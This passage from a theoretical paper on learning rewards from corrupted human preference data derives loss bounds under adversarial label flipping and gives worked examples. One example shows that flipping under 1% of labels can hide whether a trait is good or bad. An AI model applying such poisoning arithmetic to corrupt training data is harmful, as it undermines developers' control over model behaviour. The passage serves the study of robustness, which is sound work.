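The power ε^(1/4) comes from how the algorithm searches for the worst reward. It treats policy learning as a black box that returns only a policy and its estimated value. To find a direction of improvement, it perturbs θ slightly and compares the values, which magnifies any error in them. For single responses, the developer can compute this direction exactly on trusted prompts, because it is the average feature vector of the highest-scoring responses. The corruption term is then of order K√(ρε)·d^(1/4). The factor d^(1/4) appears only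 because θ may have length √d, which lets one planted comparison change the log-likelihood by a similar amount. It disappears if reward differences stay below 1 for every allowed θ.

The √d in Zhou and colleagues' bound for pessimistic policies can go as well. Let m be the average feature difference between the target and the reference. Along any direction w, the square of w·m is at most the average squared difference, which is at most ρ times the variance of the data. Choosing w = Σ⁻¹m gives

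mᵀΣ⁻¹m ≤ ρ,

so the whitened length of m is at most √ρ, not √(dρ). For flipped labels, the corruption term in the running example falls from 33 to about 0.5, leaving out constants. The sampling term, K√(d/n), is still about 1, so 100,000 comparisons are too few for a useful guarantee even on clean data.

Some dependence on dimension is unavoidable. Zhang and others proved in 2022 that in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the data include the rewards themselves, the loss can be of order dε even with uniform coverage. Zhou and colleagues argue that the same holds for preference data, since comparisons are no more informative than rewards. With the most even coverage possible, their bound is also of order dε, apart from the factor K.

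The factor of d depends on the evidence about each feature being concentrated in a few comparisons, as it is when each comparison tests only one of the d features. In the running example, about 24 comparisons would then test each feature, so an adversary who flips 1,000 labels could corrupt all the evidence about 41 features. If the policy can add one of those features to any response, reversing that feature's weight is enough to make every response worse. With normally distributed features, every comparison carries some information about every direction, and the same 1,000 flips shift the whitened weight in any chosen direction by only about 0.13.

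It is less clear whether the loss must grow as √ε when the data covers only the target. The best upper bounds grow at this rate, but the known lower bounds are linear in ε and assume uniform coverage. Nika and colleagues call it an open question whether weaker coverage makes a larger loss unavoidable.

For single responses, a simple example suggests that it does. Suppose 4% of comparisons compare a response that has some trait at strength 1 with one that lacks it, and the rest give no information about the trait. The trait's true weight is either +1 or −1. Honest annotators pick the better response 73% of the time, so an adversary can produce an even split by flipping 23% of these labels, which is just under 1% of the data set. The developer then can't tell whether the trait is good or bad.

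Suppose the policy can shift the trait by 0.2 in either direction in every response, and the target shifts it in the right direction. The target's average squared shift is 0.04, equal to the variance in the data, so ρ = 1. Whatever the developer does, the policy's reward is at least 0.2 below the target's for one of the two possible weights. This loss equals 2√ε, and in the same construction with smaller ε, it shrinks only as √ε.

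This example again depends on a trait that most comparisons lack. If the feature differences have light tails relative to their standard deviation in every direction, flipped labels bias the whitened fit by at most order ε√log(1/ε). The corruption part of the pessimistic policy's loss is then at most order √ρ · ε√log(1/ε).
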